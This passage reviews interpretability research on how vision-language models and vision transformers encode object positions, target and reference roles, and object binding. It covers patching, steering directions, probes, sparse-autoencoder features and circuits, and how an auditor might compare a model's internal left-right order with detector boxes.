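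A probe could produce such strips from each patch's column number alone, since the squares always stood in the same three places. The strips therefore don't show that the wall encodes anything about the squares. An intervention by Cui and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they amplified the encoder's position signal across all image patches, up to 55% of the wrong answers about natural photographs became correct. They conclude that this global signal is the main source of position information, and that the language model's own signal on the object patches matters mostly when the encoder's is weak or missing.

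*Beyond Semantics* (2025) suggests that amplification might be needed because the image vectors can be so large that they overwhelm the positional signal when the language model computes attention. Rescaling the vectors improved spatial answers without harming recognition. In such cases the model has the information that a symbolic layer would use, but underuses it.

### Which object is the target?

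To answer a question such as "Is A left of B?", a model must represent the positions of both objects and also which one is being located (the *target*) and which one it is compared with (the *reference*). Swapping the two roles gives "Is B left of A?", which has the opposite answer even though the positions are the same.

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt tested both parts with pairs of questions. Within each pair, the objects exchange places either only in the image (a location swap) or only in the question (a role reversal). Consistency is the share of pairs in which both answers are right. On What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 88.9% for accuracy, 81.0% for role-reversal consistency and 78.3% for location-swap consistency.

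Some drop is inevitable, since it is harder to get two answers right than one. But if the model was equally accurate on both images of a pair, it got exactly one answer right in about 21% of the location-swap pairs and neither right in less than 1%. With two possible answers, getting exactly one right means giving the same answer before and after the objects changed places, so almost all of the model's errors were answers that should have changed and didn't. An auditor who only compared single answers with the boxes would find 89% correct but miss this pattern.

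Song and colleagues then used patching to trace the computation in three VLMs. After a location swap, replacing the image tokens restored the original answer in early and middle layers. Replacing the words for the two objects restored it in middle layers, and replacing the last token restored it in late layers. After a role reversal, replacing the image tokens had no effect, because the image comes before the question and its tokens are therefore identical in both runs.

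They also replaced image activations with those from a swapped scene and counted how often the answer flipped. The table gives averages over all layers:

| Model | All image tokens replaced | Only tokens in the two objects' boxes and their rows or columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 69.1% | 11.6% |
| Pixtral | 51.2% | 5.1% |

In InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, the tokens in and around the objects account for only a small part of the effect. This fits the finding that position information extends into the background, beyond what a box or mask would select.

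To find the *role direction*, Song and colleagues took the activation of an object's word when the object was the target and subtracted the word's activation when the object was the reference. They averaged this difference over many objects and over two wordings that mention the objects in opposite orders, so that the direction would not just reflect which word came first. Reversing the roles along this direction weakened the correct answers more than random vectors of the same length did.

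Strengthening the roles instead improved role-reversal consistency in all nine combinations of model and input. With images, the gains on one part of What'sUp were small:

| Model | Role-reversal consistency | Location-swap consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 70.6% → 73.9% | 66.3% → 67.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 96.1% → 96.6% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Pixtral | 69.1% → 72.3% | 67.3% → 70.5% |

The direction came from synthetic scenes, yet it also helped with photographs. Most of the inconsistent pairs remained, however, so either the role signal has other components or the errors have other causes. A VLM can locate both objects correctly and still answer wrongly because it confuses their roles. An auditor cannot detect this kind of error from the boxes, because they contain no roles.

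### Comparing objects inside a vision transformer

Most current vision encoders are *vision transformers*, which process image patches with attention. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how such a network can compare objects. The researchers trained several vision transformers to judge whether two simple objects had the same shape and colour. In a CLIP model, attention in the first layers mostly connected patches of the same object, and around layer 6 it began to connect one object with the other. In the early layers, shape and colour were separate enough that the researchers could transfer one object's colour to another without changing the second object's shape.

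In a harder task, the network was given two pairs of objects and had to report whether both pairs had the same relation, either "same" or "different". This required it to represent the relation itself. Lepori and colleagues found a direction for "same" and one for "different", and adding the appropriate direction at layer 5 reliably flipped how the network classified a pair. In later layers, a probe could still read the relation almost perfectly, but the same intervention no longer worked reliably. A relation can remain easy to read from the activations after it has stopped affecting the answer.

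The learned relation was also narrower than a symbolic "equals". When the researchers inserted new colours or shapes, it worked for those made by adding known ones, worked somewhat for blends, and failed for random vectors. A vision transformer pretrained with DINO, which uses unlabelled images, showed no clear sequence of the two stages on the harder task.

Before a network can compare two objects, it has to determine which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Its score for patches with activations x and y is

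σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b),

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned and σ is the S-shaped function from the soft predicates. Because the formula multiplies the two activations, it can detect pairs that match in a way a weighted sum cannot. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

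Li and colleagues also tried assigning each patch to one object and then checking whether the assignments matched, but this worked less well than comparing the patches directly. Masks also assign each part of an image to one object, so a symbolic layer that receives masks is missing some of the information about which parts belong together.

There is a systematic pattern behind the 90% average. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the probability of binding two patches of the same object falls with the distance between them, until it reaches a minimum above zero. The network therefore binds large objects less well. It is also more likely to group separate objects of the same class than objects of different classes. On the shelf, it might only weakly connect the two ends of a long board but partly merge neighbouring cups. A symbolic layer starts from a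 yes-or-no assignment of pixels to cup A or cup B, which is sharper than anything the probe found.

### Features that resist naming

Researchers also look for features without deciding in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined about 6,600 such features by hand. Features in early layers were mostly simple, such as colours and lines, and those in late layers often matched objects or their parts. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. They included features for vanishing points and for "the subtle space between two objects".

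A rule about even spacing depends on the width of the space between objects, which the relation left-of does not record. A feature that responds to such a space may not measure its width, and nobody has shown that this one does. Someone who named it "gap" would have to test it with different widths, objects and backgrounds before using it in a rule.

Other features in these networks respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. One feature responds to the left side of an object. The researchers traced its activation to several of these position features and to an error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to represent. Even this relatively clear feature is therefore only partly explained. It also describes part of one object rather than the relation "left of" between two objects.

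Naming methods can make features look clearer than they are. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how CLIP recognizes icons for abstract words, such as a face with flames for "angry". They named each feature after the concepts it correlated with across many images, but allowed only concepts that appeared in the current image. A feature that responds to both red things and circles gets the name "red" in an image that has red things but no circles. This makes the explanation of a single image easy to read. It also guarantees that every name fits the image, so a plausible list of names is weak evidence that the features have those meanings.

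Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct word about sevenfold, while a random control had almost no effect. But to nearly restore the original score, Ding and colleagues had to keep the traced features plus another 3% to 4% of the most active features outside them. They also found that the model processed icons containing written words by a different route, from simple shapes to text, so the same label can come from recognizing a picture or reading a word.

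One image can support several explanations even within a single class. Żukowska and colleagues searched vision transformers for *circuits*, small sets of internal connections sufficient to reproduce a decision. In one model, fewer than 10% of the connections gave almost the original accuracy on a class. But when they repeated the search with different images of that class, the circuits overlapped only partly, with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. At 0.7, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 82. The researchers think the network contains several partly redundant ways of reaching the same decision. If so, a diagram of one circuit may show only one of them.

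### Checking the model's internal order

Spatial IDs raise the possibility of applying symbolic rules inside the model. For cups A and B, the auditor could compute

m = (φ_A − φ_B) · h,

using the activations of the two object words after subtracting each word's average. If h points to the right, a negative m means that the model has placed A to the left of B. The auditor can compare this internal order with the boxes from a separate detector and with the model's answer:

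| Internal order | Answer | What the auditor should suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| matches the boxes | wrong | the roles, or a later language step |
| contradicts the boxes | wrong | the vision encoder, or the transfer of position to the words |
| contradicts the boxes | right | the answer came from another signal, or the reading of m is wrong |

Kang and colleagues tried a similar diagnosis on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2. In both models, wrong answers tended to occur with wrong spatial IDs, so the language steps that followed were probably not the main problem. Inserting the correct IDs at LLaVA's first layer raised its accuracy by 13.4%, which suggests that the image had supplied poor position information. Llama had less room to improve, and its best gain was about 1%, from inserting them at a middle layer.

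These experiments support the view that some VLMs contain an internal counterpart to left-of that a symbolic layer could check. That counterpart is a measured value, m, rather than a named relation. It can be large, small or close to zero, so the auditor needs a threshold, as with a soft predicate. In some models the horizontal and vertical directions are strongly correlated, so a cup that is higher up may also appear further to the right. Words other than the object words also carry position. In one Qwen model, applying the IDs to the object words reversed 72% of answers, and applying them to the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%.

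For left-right and above-below in small open models, the evidence supports using m to find the source of an error, but not replacing the boxes with it in a pass-or-fail rule. The evidence for depth is much weaker, and these studies did not look for internal representations of contact or containment. Kang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues traced three with 7 to 12 billion. Larger models might organize position differently.

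### Does a correct relation explain the answer?

A correct relation does not show why the model gave its answer. In one text-only test in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, two language models answered "left" or "above" almost every time, whatever the true relation was, and were right on half of the questions. The paired questions revealed this, since both models scored 0% on both kinds of consistency.

To show that position contributed to a particular answer, the auditor can swap the cups in the image, or swap their spatial IDs and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If the answer changes with the position but not with the colours, the background or any writing, the relation is a reasonable explanation of that answer, although other features may also have contributed.

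The published percentages can't replace these tests. If an intervention reverses 64% of a model's answers, that average doesn't show whether it would reverse a new one. Some of the patching studies also used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its failures. The internal tests require access to the activations, which providers of closed models rarely give. For those models, an auditor can edit the image and ask paired questions, but can't trace how the model used position to produce its answer.
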